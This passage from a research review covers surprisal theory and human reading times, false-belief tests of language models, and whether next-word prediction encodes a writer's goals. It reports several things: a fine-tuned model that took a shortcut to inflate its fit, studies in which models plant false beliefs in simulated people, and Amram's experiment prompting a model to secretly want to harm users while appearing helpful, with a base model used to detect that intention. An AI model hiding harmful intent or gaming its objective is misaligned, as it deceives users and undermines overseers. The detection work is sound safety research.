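This training used a regression to predict reading times from the model's surprisals and adjusted the model's parameters to make those predictions more accurate. In early attempts, the model took the shortcut of lowering its surprisal on all the other words, which raised the number of milliseconds per bit and so inflated the predicted slowdown. Yoshida and colleagues added a penalty to keep the rate close to its original value. They also tested the model only on sentences it had not trained on, with different ambiguous verbs and critical words.

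Before the extra training, the smallest GPT-2 captured about 7% of the human slowdown for the "fed" sentences, 15% for the "attacked" ones and 19% for the "found" ones. Afterwards it captured about 73%, 73% and 83%, and put the three types in the right order.

The model seems to have learned something fairly general. A copy trained only on the "fed" type predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" type, up from 9.6. The extra training also improved the fit to three sets of ordinary reading times, even though it made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity on the Natural Stories texts from 53 to 80.

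It did much worse on another kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", although the verb is easier to predict in the first. The usual explanation is that readers must retrieve "the reporter" from further back in memory. When Yoshida and colleagues trained models on sentences like these, the best one captured only 22% of the slowdown, and their fit to ordinary reading mostly got worse.

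This failure suggests that the method cannot reproduce every pattern, so predictability may really cause the garden-path effects. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the regression for the reporter sentences left out the surprisal of the preceding words. More training data might also help, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge.

Their result refutes the claim that no language model's surprisals could account for most of a garden-path effect, but it does not show that readers share the model's expectations, because the model learned those expectations from reading times. Van Schijndel and Linzen had anticipated this problem. They imagined a model that detects each type of garden path and divides the probabilities by whatever number makes its predictions match the data. To avoid this, they recommended choosing models by an independent standard, such as perplexity.

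### A model for every pattern

Cotterell proved that for essentially any pattern of difficulty, some language model has surprisals that match it. The proof constructs the model directly from the difficulties.

Take the context "The children went outside to" and suppose, absurdly, that readers need an extra 30 milliseconds for "play", 20 for "eat" and 10 for "evaporate". Suppose also that these are the only possible next words. At a rate of 10 milliseconds per bit, the construction is:

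probability of a word = 2^(−difficulty/10) / (sum of 2^(−difficulty/10) over all the words)

(Cotterell uses natural logarithms and a rate of 1, which changes only the units.) The three powers of 2 are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 7/8. Dividing each by 7/8 gives the probabilities:

| Word | Difficulty | Probability | Surprisal | 10 × surprisal + 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play | 30 ms | 1/7 | 2.807 bits | 30 ms |
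| eat | 20 ms | 2/7 | 1.807 bits | 20 ms |
| evaporate | 10 ms | 4/7 | 0.807 bits | 10 ms |

The last column is calculated from surprisal theory's equation, with a = 10 and b = 1.93, and it matches the reading times exactly. A supporter of the theory could say that these readers expected the children to evaporate. If the readers had instead found "play" easiest, the same method would have produced a model that assigned "play" a high probability.

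The probabilities a language model assigns to whole texts must also add up to 1. Their sum could be less than 1 if the recipe made endings so improbable that some texts never stopped. Cotterell shows that this cannot happen if there is an upper limit on how difficult it is to reach the end of a text, which is a safe assumption about people.

The baseline b is harder to justify, because the construction lets it differ in every context, while the regressions that researchers use allow it less freedom. In practice this makes little difference, because a reading experiment usually measures only one word in each context. Even with a fixed baseline, a model could give that word whatever probability its reading time requires and divide the rest among the unmeasured words.

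Specifying that the probabilities must be p_H, the reader's own, doesn't make the theory testable, because nobody can observe p_H directly. If researchers infer p_H from reading times, it will always fit those times, much as one can always find preferences that fit a person's choices.

### The assumption that made the theory testable

Cotterell argues that researchers did not notice this for two decades because they tacitly assumed that the right model was the one closest to p_C, the distribution that produced the texts. This is the corpus assumption, and it makes surprisal theory testable because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text without looking at reading times.

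Cotterell compares this to a problem in evolutionary biology. "Survival of the fittest" is circular if the fittest are by definition those that survive and reproduce. It became testable once philosophers of biology defined fitness by an organism's physical traits and its environment, which biologists can examine before counting its offspring. The corpus likewise made surprisal theory testable.

If p_C is the right model, models very close to it should predict reading times best. Inverse scaling is evidence against this, since the best fit comes from models further from p_C. Cotterell concludes that the corpus assumption is false and that nothing has replaced it as a way of choosing the model.

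In a footnote, Cotterell points out a gap in the argument, which assumes that the largest models are approaching p_C itself. If no model of a given design can represent p_C exactly, training will lead to the closest model that the design allows. The fit to reading times could then rise and fall as models approach that one, even if p_C would have predicted reading times better than any of the models. Cotterell thinks modern networks are flexible enough to make this unlikely, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

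Models trained on the web approach the distribution of web text, which is only one kind of corpus. Cotterell leaves open whether the corpus assumption might hold for another kind, conversational speech.

In practice, researchers had already loosened the rule. Many studies compare dozens of models, report which one fits reading times best and recommend it. Anyone who now uses the smallest GPT-2 because it fits reading times well has used reading times to help choose the model.

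### Independent limits on the reader

Cotterell considers two replies. The first is that readers do try to match the statistics of language, but have limited memory and time. Models that predict better than any person could would then fit people worse. Cotterell welcomes this reply, provided its supporters specify the limits and establish them without using reading times. Otherwise they can explain any mismatch by inventing a new limit.

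The second reply is that no theory can be tested on its own. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration is also untestable if a force is defined as whatever makes the equation true. It becomes testable when other laws, such as the law of gravity, specify the forces in advance. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they predicted a planet called Vulcan, which did not exist. Cotterell thinks that recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan, and gives Yoshida and colleagues' fine-tuning as an example.

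That seems a little harsh. Their model successfully predicted results for types of garden path it had not trained on, and for ordinary text, which an after-the-fact adjustment would not do. But it was still predicting reading times. The result would be more convincing if the model's most probable words were also the ones people supply in a cloze task.

Cotterell wants researchers to derive the model from facts about readers that they can establish independently. The most developed proposals concern memory. Michael Hahn and colleagues, for example, worked out which words a reader with a fixed amount of memory should remember to best predict the next word. Three experiments on sentences with nested clauses confirmed the predictions. However, the researchers fed the remembered words into GPT-2, which isn't derived from facts about readers.

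Memory limits of this kind may make the garden-path problem worse. Huang and colleagues point out that someone with an imperfect memory of "When the girl attacked the lamb" could decide, on reaching "remained", that there had been a comma after "attacked". That would make "remained" easier to read, so the predicted slowdown would be even smaller.

Another proposal is to train models only on the kind and amount of language that children encounter. Cotterell objects that with so little text, the design of the network would largely determine the result, and someone would have to justify that design too. Yoshida and colleagues instead suggest treating the competing structures as a claim about the brain. If readers keep several structures active at once, brain recordings might reveal them. Surprisal theory and reanalysis would then be competing explanations, because readers who already have the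 correct structure in mind don't need to rebuild it.

### Are the models interchangeable?

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object instead to researchers treating surprisals from any language model as measurements of the same thing. The lowercase "s" in the title distinguishes the number from the theory.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the small GPT-2, a Pythia model of similar size and RoBERTa, which learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92 on words that people had supplied in a cloze task. But in Pythia, the probability of these words rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa it changed sharply at the last layer. The top guesses from Pythia's early layers were mostly fragments of computer code, while GPT-2's were mostly real words at every layer.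 The researchers conclude that each model amounts to a different hypothesis about how prediction works, and that a good fit to readers explains little unless researchers know what produced it.

In Levy's version of the theory, these differences don't matter because only the final probabilities affect reading. Cotterell also thinks the argument proves too much, since any measurement of an abstract theory has to use some particular mechanism. The argument works better against treating a good fit as an explanation of how people read than against using surprisal as a measurement.

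Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in Natural Stories, one of the most widely used datasets in this research. Its original release misaligned the self-paced reading times with the words by one position. More than 120 papers cite the dataset, and the main response has been to advise researchers to rerun their analyses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are more worried that surprisal seemed to work so well on the misaligned data, because the theory is about the effort of processing the current word.

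Part of the answer may be that the usual regressions already allow for slowdowns that appear a word late, which could absorb some of the shift. The error makes the exact figures from Natural Stories less reliable, but inverse scaling does not depend on them, since it also appears in other datasets.

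## Whether next-word probabilities track what a character believes

Reading times, brain responses and word guesses all measure what a reader expects to come next. But a reader also keeps track of what the characters in a story know, and a character can be wrong about something the reader knows. To predict what that character will do, the reader has to reason from the character's false belief rather than from the facts.

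Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether someone can track what another person believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave children one version in the early 1980s. In it, Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. The child has to point to where Maxi will look. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

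The task is easy to adapt to language models because the answer is a single word. Researchers can cut the story off just before that word and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the names of the two places.

### The box and the basket

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 192 short passages to test this. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. In the false-belief version, Sean is in the kitchen when Anna moves it. In the true-belief version, he watches her. The passage stops after either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

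There are 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. Every version mentions each place twice. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence contains "thinks", which place the text mentions first and which it mentions last. A model that always favored the object's real location, or the last place mentioned, would therefore be right exactly half the time.

The score for a passage compares the probabilities of the place where the object started and the place where it ended up:

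log odds = log₂ P(start) − log₂ P(end)

The log odds are the surprisal of "basket" minus the surprisal of "box". If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.24 and "basket" 0.06, "box" is four times as probable and the log odds are +2 bits. The log odds should be positive if Sean missed the move and negative if he saw it.

A model can be sensitive to what a character knows and still get many passages wrong. Suppose its log odds for the start location are +4 when the character missed the move and +1 when the character saw it. The character's knowledge shifts the score by 3 bits in the right direction, but the model still favors the start location every time, so it is right on only half the passages.

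Trott and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Its log odds shifted in the right direction, and it favored the correct place in 74.5% of the passages. People who each read one passage and filled in the last word were right 82.7% of the time. That figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 participants, who answered incorrectly about where the object really was at the start or end. When almost everyone who named one of the two places is included, human accuracy is 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues think the 82.7% figure better reflects people who were paying attention. This seems reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to the factual questions named neither place.

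### Forty-one open models

GPT-3 was a single model, and OpenAI never released its training text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 downloadable models from five families on the same passages. The character's knowledge had a statistically significant effect on the log odds in 14 of them, always in the right direction. Average accuracy across all 41 was only 56.4%. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored best, matching GPT-3's 74.5%.

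Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. By that trend, a model ten times the size of the best one should match people, but size predicted scores only loosely. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 outscored the 32-billion-parameter version, and seven larger models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew.

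The researchers also used a regression to test whether a model's log odds could fully account for people's answers. For every model, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the regression's predictions, so none of the models' probabilities captured everything people use to work out what a character knows.

Larger models predicted people's answers better, although larger models usually predict reading times worse. The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variance in the human log odds, which the researchers calculated from how many people chose each place. Larger models still predicted answers better after the regression controlled for what the character knew, so they were picking up something else that affected people's answers.

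The two trends may be compatible. The models are still less accurate than people on the false-belief passages, so they may be on the rising part of a curve like the one for reading times. The false-belief test is also more like the cloze task than like natural reading, and larger models matched people better on the cloze task too.

### When the character is right

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families on the 192 passages and scored the true-belief and false-belief versions separately. Larger models did better on the false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief ones, a pattern that a single accuracy score can hide. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the gap between the two versions is much larger for the models.

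This table shows how often four OLMo 2 models favored the object's original location at the end of the main stage of next-word training. The percentages are converted from Kouwenhoven and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Character and last sentence | Correct | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 100% | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 0% | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |
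| Missed the move, no "thinks" | 100% | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Saw the move, no "thinks" | 0% | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

In passages with "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model correctly favors the original location 94% of the time when the character has a false belief, but it also favors that location 81% of the time when the character watched the object move. The difference is only 13 percentage points, compared with 44 points in passages without "thinks".

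Averaged over both kinds of last sentence, the character's knowledge makes a difference of 3 points for the smallest model, then 15, 28 and 46 points for the larger ones. People's accuracy of 82.7% implies a difference of about 65 points. Larger models therefore respond more to what the character knows. But they do worse on true beliefs because they also lean more toward the original location regardless of what the character knows, especially after "thinks".

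Four models from one family are limited evidence, and the detailed results depend on the method. The 32-billion-parameter model is the most accurate overall in this table, while Trott and colleagues found the 13-billion-parameter model most accurate. They tested the finished models, and the two groups also calculated the probabilities of whole words differently.

### What "thinks" suggests

People show the "thinks" effect too. In Trott and colleagues' reanalysis of the human answers, participants were more likely to choose the original location when the last sentence contained "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The effect was about as strong in people as the average across the 41 models, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. But what the character knew had a much stronger effect on people than on any of the models.

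Both research groups explain the effect by what "thinks" implies in ordinary use. "Alex thinks the shop is open" suggests that the shop may be closed, because a speaker who was sure it was open would probably say "Alex knows the shop is open" or just "the shop is open". A model trained on enough text could learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief.

If so, some of these errors could be good predictions of text. A writer has little reason to mention where Sean thinks the book is unless Sean is wrong, so a reader who sees "thinks" might reasonably expect a mistake even if Sean watched the book move. On the test, that expectation is an error because the correct answer depends only on what Sean saw. A model could therefore do worse on this half of the test as it gets better at predicting what people write.

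### A direction for "think"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether this effect drives the answers by changing the internal workings of the instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took a layer's vector at the end of a passage with "thinks" and subtracted the vector for the same passage without it. They combined these differences from 11 of the stories into a single "think" direction and tested it on the twelfth, so the direction contained nothing specific to that story.

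They then either added the direction to the model's vectors at a middle layer or subtracted it. On passages without "thinks", adding it made the model favor the original location more often, so accuracy rose for false beliefs and fell for true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. On true-belief passages with "thinks", subtracting the direction raised accuracy. On false-belief passages with "thinks", accuracy fell whether they added or subtracted the direction, perhaps because it was already so high that adding the direction could only lower it.

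The experiment is good evidence of a shortcut. The word "thinks" pushes the model toward the original location whether or not the character saw the move, so the model can answer false-belief stories correctly without tracking beliefs. Testing it only on false-belief stories with "thinks" would therefore overestimate its ability to track them. But the shortcut cannot fully explain the larger models' answers. The first two rows of the table use the same word, and the 32-billion-parameter model still favors the original location 33 points more often when the character missed the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise do not conclude that the models have no real understanding of beliefs.

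The direction may also contain more than "think", because the paired sentences also end differently, one in "are in the" and the other in "from the". The researchers acknowledge that they compared only two verbs and that others, such as "believe" and "assume", still need testing.

Later training does not reliably remove the effect of the word "thinks". Of the 17 models, those trained to follow instructions did somewhat better on false beliefs described without it, but those trained to reason step by step did worse, so the word made even more difference for them.

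### Who moved the wine?

If a model tracks who knows what, its next-word probabilities should also match what the other character believes. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, changed the name in the last sentence so that it began "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The only correct answer is the fridge, because Marta moved the wine herself.

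On sentences like this, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tended to favor the original location, in this case the garage. The error was stronger when the first character held a false belief, as if the model had attributed David's mistake to Marta too. The model could usually report where an object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the character who moved it later. People would need to know who first put the object there to work out whose belief was out of date. The model's success on the standard question therefore seems to rest on a patchy account of the story.

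The same researchers followed the models through training. OLMo 2 generally learned the facts of a scene before it did well on beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved on beliefs, and only late in training. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion training tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief task.

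Rivière and colleagues also found that Pythia models of every size they tested stayed at chance throughout training. The Pythia versions that best match reading times therefore show no sign of tracking what a character knows.

### Naming a belief and using it

All these models are small by the standards of 2026. Leading chat models had already matched people on the classic stories by 2024, when *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reported near-perfect scores for both. Since then, researchers have turned to tests in which a model has to act on a belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can predict someone's mental state in words and then act inconsistently with that prediction.

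These newer tests score answers and actions, not next-word probabilities. The models have also had a lot of training beyond next-word prediction, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. The results show what current systems can do, but not how much of that ability comes from predicting text.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a team game. The model reads who enters and leaves a room and which objects go into which containers. It then reads, for example, that its teammate will have to name what is in the bag, and that a right answer earns a point. The model can tell the teammate what is there and lose half a point, or pass and lose nothing. Telling is the right move if someone switched the object while the teammate was out, but it needlessly loses half a point if the teammate already has the right answer.

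When models had to choose without writing any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched the ten people who took the test on tasks about other players' knowledge. No model did well on a task about its own knowledge, in which it had left the room and needed to ask what had changed. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on every task.

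Ackerman then examined models that had at least partly succeeded without written reasoning. They were right 99.7% of the time when asked directly what a misinformed teammate believed. But they chose correctly between telling the teammate and passing only 64% of the time in the scenarios that contrasted false beliefs with true ones, where guessing would give 50%. Models that answered immediately tended to tell the teammate even when the teammate was already right. Accuracy rose to 97% when the prompt listed what each player knew. The models understood the rules and could name the belief, but had trouble working out the belief and acting on it in a single step.

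Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made models create beliefs. A model might have to make a hotel guest believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For comparison, the researchers wrote a story that produced the same beliefs and asked the model questions about it, all of which it had to answer correctly. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, for the four strongest models:

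| Model | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models scored about the same on the questions, with GPT-5 the lowest. But GPT-5 was far better than the others at creating beliefs, and it was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. It succeeded at 74 tasks for which it had failed the questions, so acting on beliefs is not simply a harder version of answering questions about them. The comparison with people is less exact, because they dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, which Slater and colleagues take as a hint that it may rely more on word associations.

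### Familiar stories

False-belief stories all follow much the same plot, which appears many times in the text that models learn from. A model could answer correctly by learning that when an object moves while someone is away, the next word is usually its first location. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that a small change to a story can make a model fail. He took a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes the label, and made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 often answered the original story correctly but still attributed the false belief to the person in the altered one.

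One reply is that such a mistake may have little to do with beliefs. To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a model has to infer that people can see through the bag, and the same review cites evidence that many of these errors come from misunderstanding the physical situation.

Another reply is to use stories that a model can't have memorized. Trott and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no trace of them in OLMo 2's public training data. That rules out memorized answers, but the stories still follow the usual plot, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the largest OLMo 2 had learned it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories designed so that none of following the usual plot, copying, or favoring the most recent place gives the right answer, and reports that models can still distinguish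 a character's belief from reality.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers could read a character's belief, separately from the facts, in the internal activity of two models with about 7 billion parameters. Such representations become more reliable in larger models. But irrelevant changes in wording disturb a model's representation of the character's belief much more than its representation of the facts.

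In Ackerman's game, models that answered immediately became less accurate when a scenario included more changes in what the players knew or believed, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect. One would expect this pattern if the models were updating a record of each player's beliefs, though Ackerman calls the evidence only suggestive.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should pick "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", the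 only word unrelated to either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations but did worse in the third, unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. The other 13 models did much worse overall. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of them coordinated as expected in about 20% to 30% of games, and their written reasoning often confused what the two players knew. This suggests that familiar plots partly explain the smaller models' success on stories but don't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results well. But the test has only ten sets of words, and Rocca and colleagues did not give it to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word sets, which may have made the intended choices easier for it to find.

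Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs, some of which tried to predict the player's next move. People did slightly worse against the programs that looked further ahead, and a DeepSeek model did much worse. GPT-5 outperformed people at every level and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. In another game, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people until it was prompted to predict its opponent's move first, and then it did about as well as they did. Both games avoid familiar plots, but the opponents followed fixed rules, so a player could also win by spotting patterns in their moves without attributing beliefs to them.

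## How predicting a text could teach a model what its writer wants

A false-belief story specifies who saw what, but most text gives no such information about its writer. Product reviewers rarely state whether they want to warn other buyers or make a sale, yet that goal affects almost every sentence they write. *Language Models as Agent Models* argues that a next-word predictor could learn about goals from their effect on the text.

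In Andreas's account, writers have beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. Together these produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. A training corpus contains only the words. But if intentions shape words, then the earlier words of a text are evidence about the writer's intention, which is evidence about the later words. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so the most common beliefs in the training text are little help in completing the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A plausible continuation depends on what else someone who does believe it would believe.

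Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed a different set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author and listed ten statements that author believed. A small LSTM learned to predict these articles without any information about who wrote them. Even so, a simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

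The network learned that each article has a single author, but the network as a whole had no consistent opinions, since one article could contradict the next. Web text has a similar but much messier structure, and Andreas grants that some of it comes from automated processes or serves no particular purpose. The toy authors differed only in their beliefs and had no goals, so the experiment supports the argument about desires only by analogy.

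### A weighted sum over goals

Suppose a writer has one of several possible goals. The probability of the next word is then an average of the predictions for each goal, weighted by how probable that goal is given the text so far:

P(word | text) = sum over goals of P(goal | text) × P(word | text, goal)

Once the word appears, each goal's weight changes according to how well that goal predicted it:

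new weight = old weight × P(word | text, goal) / P(word | text)

Imagine that someone is writing about a blender, either to sell it or to report how well it works, and that both goals start with a weight of 0.5. The text begins "This blender is" and continues "simply the best". With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

| Word | Probability if selling | Probability if reporting | Weighted prediction | Weight on selling afterwards |
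|---|---|---|---|---|
| simply | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| best | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

A seller is four times as likely as a reporter to write "simply", so the weight on selling rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both are equally likely to write "the", so that word leaves the weights unchanged. A predictor would give "best" a probability of 0.25 with the original weights and gives it 0.34 with the updated ones. The update saves log₂(0.34 / 0.25), or about 0.44 bits, on that word. Training rewards such savings without anyone having to label the text with its writer's goal.

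A predictor that has to infer the writer's goal does almost as well as one that knows it from the start. The weighted sum gives a whole text at least the probability that the predictor who knows the goal would give it, multiplied by the goal's initial weight. Its total surprisal is therefore at most log₂(1 / initial weight) bits higher. With two equally likely goals, the difference is at most one bit for the entire document, however long it is.

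The formula describes the correct probabilities, but not how a network computes them. An enormous table of counts could contain the same numbers with no separate entry for goals, as in Levy's argument about reading. Andreas expects networks to represent goals anyway, just as they learn to represent grammar without being taught it. His view is plausible because no table could cover every text that people have yet to write, but researchers have to check it inside real networks.

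Real models behave similarly, at least outwardly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from a character such as a narcissist, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. The probability rose slowly, then steeply, and then leveled off, as it would if evidence were being added up on a logarithmic scale. The predictions of a formula based on this idea had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities in held-out conditions. To fit, though, the formula had to count each extra answer for less than the one before, whereas an ideal calculation would count independent answers equally.

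### What an intention is worth in bits

Training rewards this inference more when the goal affects more of the text. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per word, and knowing whether a writer wants to persuade or inform would reduce that by an average of 0.05 bits. Over a 500-word article, this would save 25 bits. If the two goals are equally common, the model would lose at most one of those bits by having to infer the goal from the text.

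| What the goal does | Saving per word, averaged over all text | New perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes most words in every article | 0.048 bits | 7.74 |
| Changes one word in 500 by one bit | 0.002 bits | 7.99 |
| Shapes most words, but in one article out of 1,000 | At most 0.00005 bits | 8.00 |
| Produces the same text as another goal | 0 bits | 8 |

The second row overstates what a model can save by reading the text alone. If a goal affects only one word, nothing earlier in the text reveals it, so a model can make the saving only if it learns the goal from another source. In the last row, each word has the same probability under both goals, so the weights on the two goals never change, and no amount of text can show which one the writer has. People who hide their intentions try to write text as close to this case as they can.

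Average perplexity is therefore a very poor measure of whether a model represents rare or hidden intentions. One model might have a perplexity of 7.99 and another 8.00 because the first is better at recognizing hidden motives, or because it is slightly better at placing commas. Models may still learn about rare intentions, since doing so could improve their predictions a lot in the few texts where the intention matters, even if the average improvement is tiny. Large models do learn facts that seldom come up, such as where Elvis Presley was born.

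An experiment with artificial text shows that average prediction performance can hide differences between models. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated each text from one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. They trained some models with labels for those choices in front of half the texts, and others with no labels. On new texts without labels, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well on average.

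But the models differed greatly in how much text they needed to work out the grammar. Given only the first five symbols of a text, the models that had never seen labels continued it grammatically 81% of the time, while those that had seen all five labels never did. Given 50 symbols, the two groups scored 83% and 82%. Results from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were consistent with this. After five symbols, the classifiers could identify the full grammar only at about chance level in the models that had relied on labels. Average loss didn't reveal the difference, presumably because most symbols come later in a text, when both groups have enough evidence. Like a writer's goal, a grammar is a hidden cause of the text.

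Even a very weak trace of an intention can become detectable over many texts. In Amram (2026), *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, the writer was a language model, a chat version of Olmo 3 7B. Its hidden instructions were to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully, because it had no opportunity to do harm. It answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and filters removed any answer that looked harmful.

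Amram then used the base version of Olmo 3, which had not been trained as an assistant, to calculate the probability of each answer twice, once after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the evidence for the harmful intention, as in the blender example. Single answers gave little evidence. In four samples from a similar test, which compared secret harm with a secret wish for friendship, each answer shifted the odds by about two bits or less. But when Amram added up the evidence from 30 answers, the method ranked the secretly harmful writer above the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked directly which writer was which.

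So a next-word predictor's probabilities can contain information about a hidden intention even when that information barely helps it predict each word. But extracting the information required a written description of the right intention. When the description mentioned only "a hidden intention", the method also flagged a model that had openly been told to love owls, which suggests that it was mostly detecting whether the model had been given an instruction. People who hide their motives may also leave different traces than a model following a prompt does.

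### Early evidence from inside networks

If a model uses a writer's intention to predict words, researchers should be able to find a representation of that intention in the network's internal activity, and changing the representation should change the output. *Language Models as Agent Models* surveyed the evidence available in 2022, all of it from models that are now obsolete.

The oldest example dates from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable, and on movie reviews it predicted the rating with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Tracking a reviewer's attitude helps a model predict text because this kind of intention affects words throughout the review.

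In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues studied models that processed text adventures and laboratory instructions. A simple classifier could read the state of the objects from the models' activity with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text only implied. When the researchers edited the models' representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, the models never suggested pouring it out. Andreas interprets this as a representation of beliefs, but the models could equally have been representing the situation without attributing a belief to anyone.

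The evidence about desires came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, as expected if they had become better at predicting what people write. The researchers then put a passage before the questions describing a Professor Smith who answers truthfully after careful thought, and truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A passage of conspiracy theories lowered them to under 20%. Because the first passage stated the writer's goal, it showed that models could use a goal but not that they could infer one. The second required more inference. Even with the Professor Smith passage, about 42% of the answers were wrong, and Andreas describes all these findings as narrow slices of belief and intention.

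### Reading and changing intentions in newer models

More recently, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages to a model in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Each pair of messages ended in identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and only the clause before those words revealed what the sender wanted. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, and tested it on phrasings that were not in its training data.

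In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe identified the sender's wish every time, while a classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time. The probe was 99% accurate in versions of Qwen and Llama that had not yet had instruction training. This is the most direct evidence here that next-word training can produce a representation of what a writer wants. The clauses in this test stated the wish fairly openly. When clauses only hinted at it, the probe was still 87% to 95% accurate across six models, compared with 65% for word counts. For example, "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the sender wants appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" suggests that the sender wants scrutiny.

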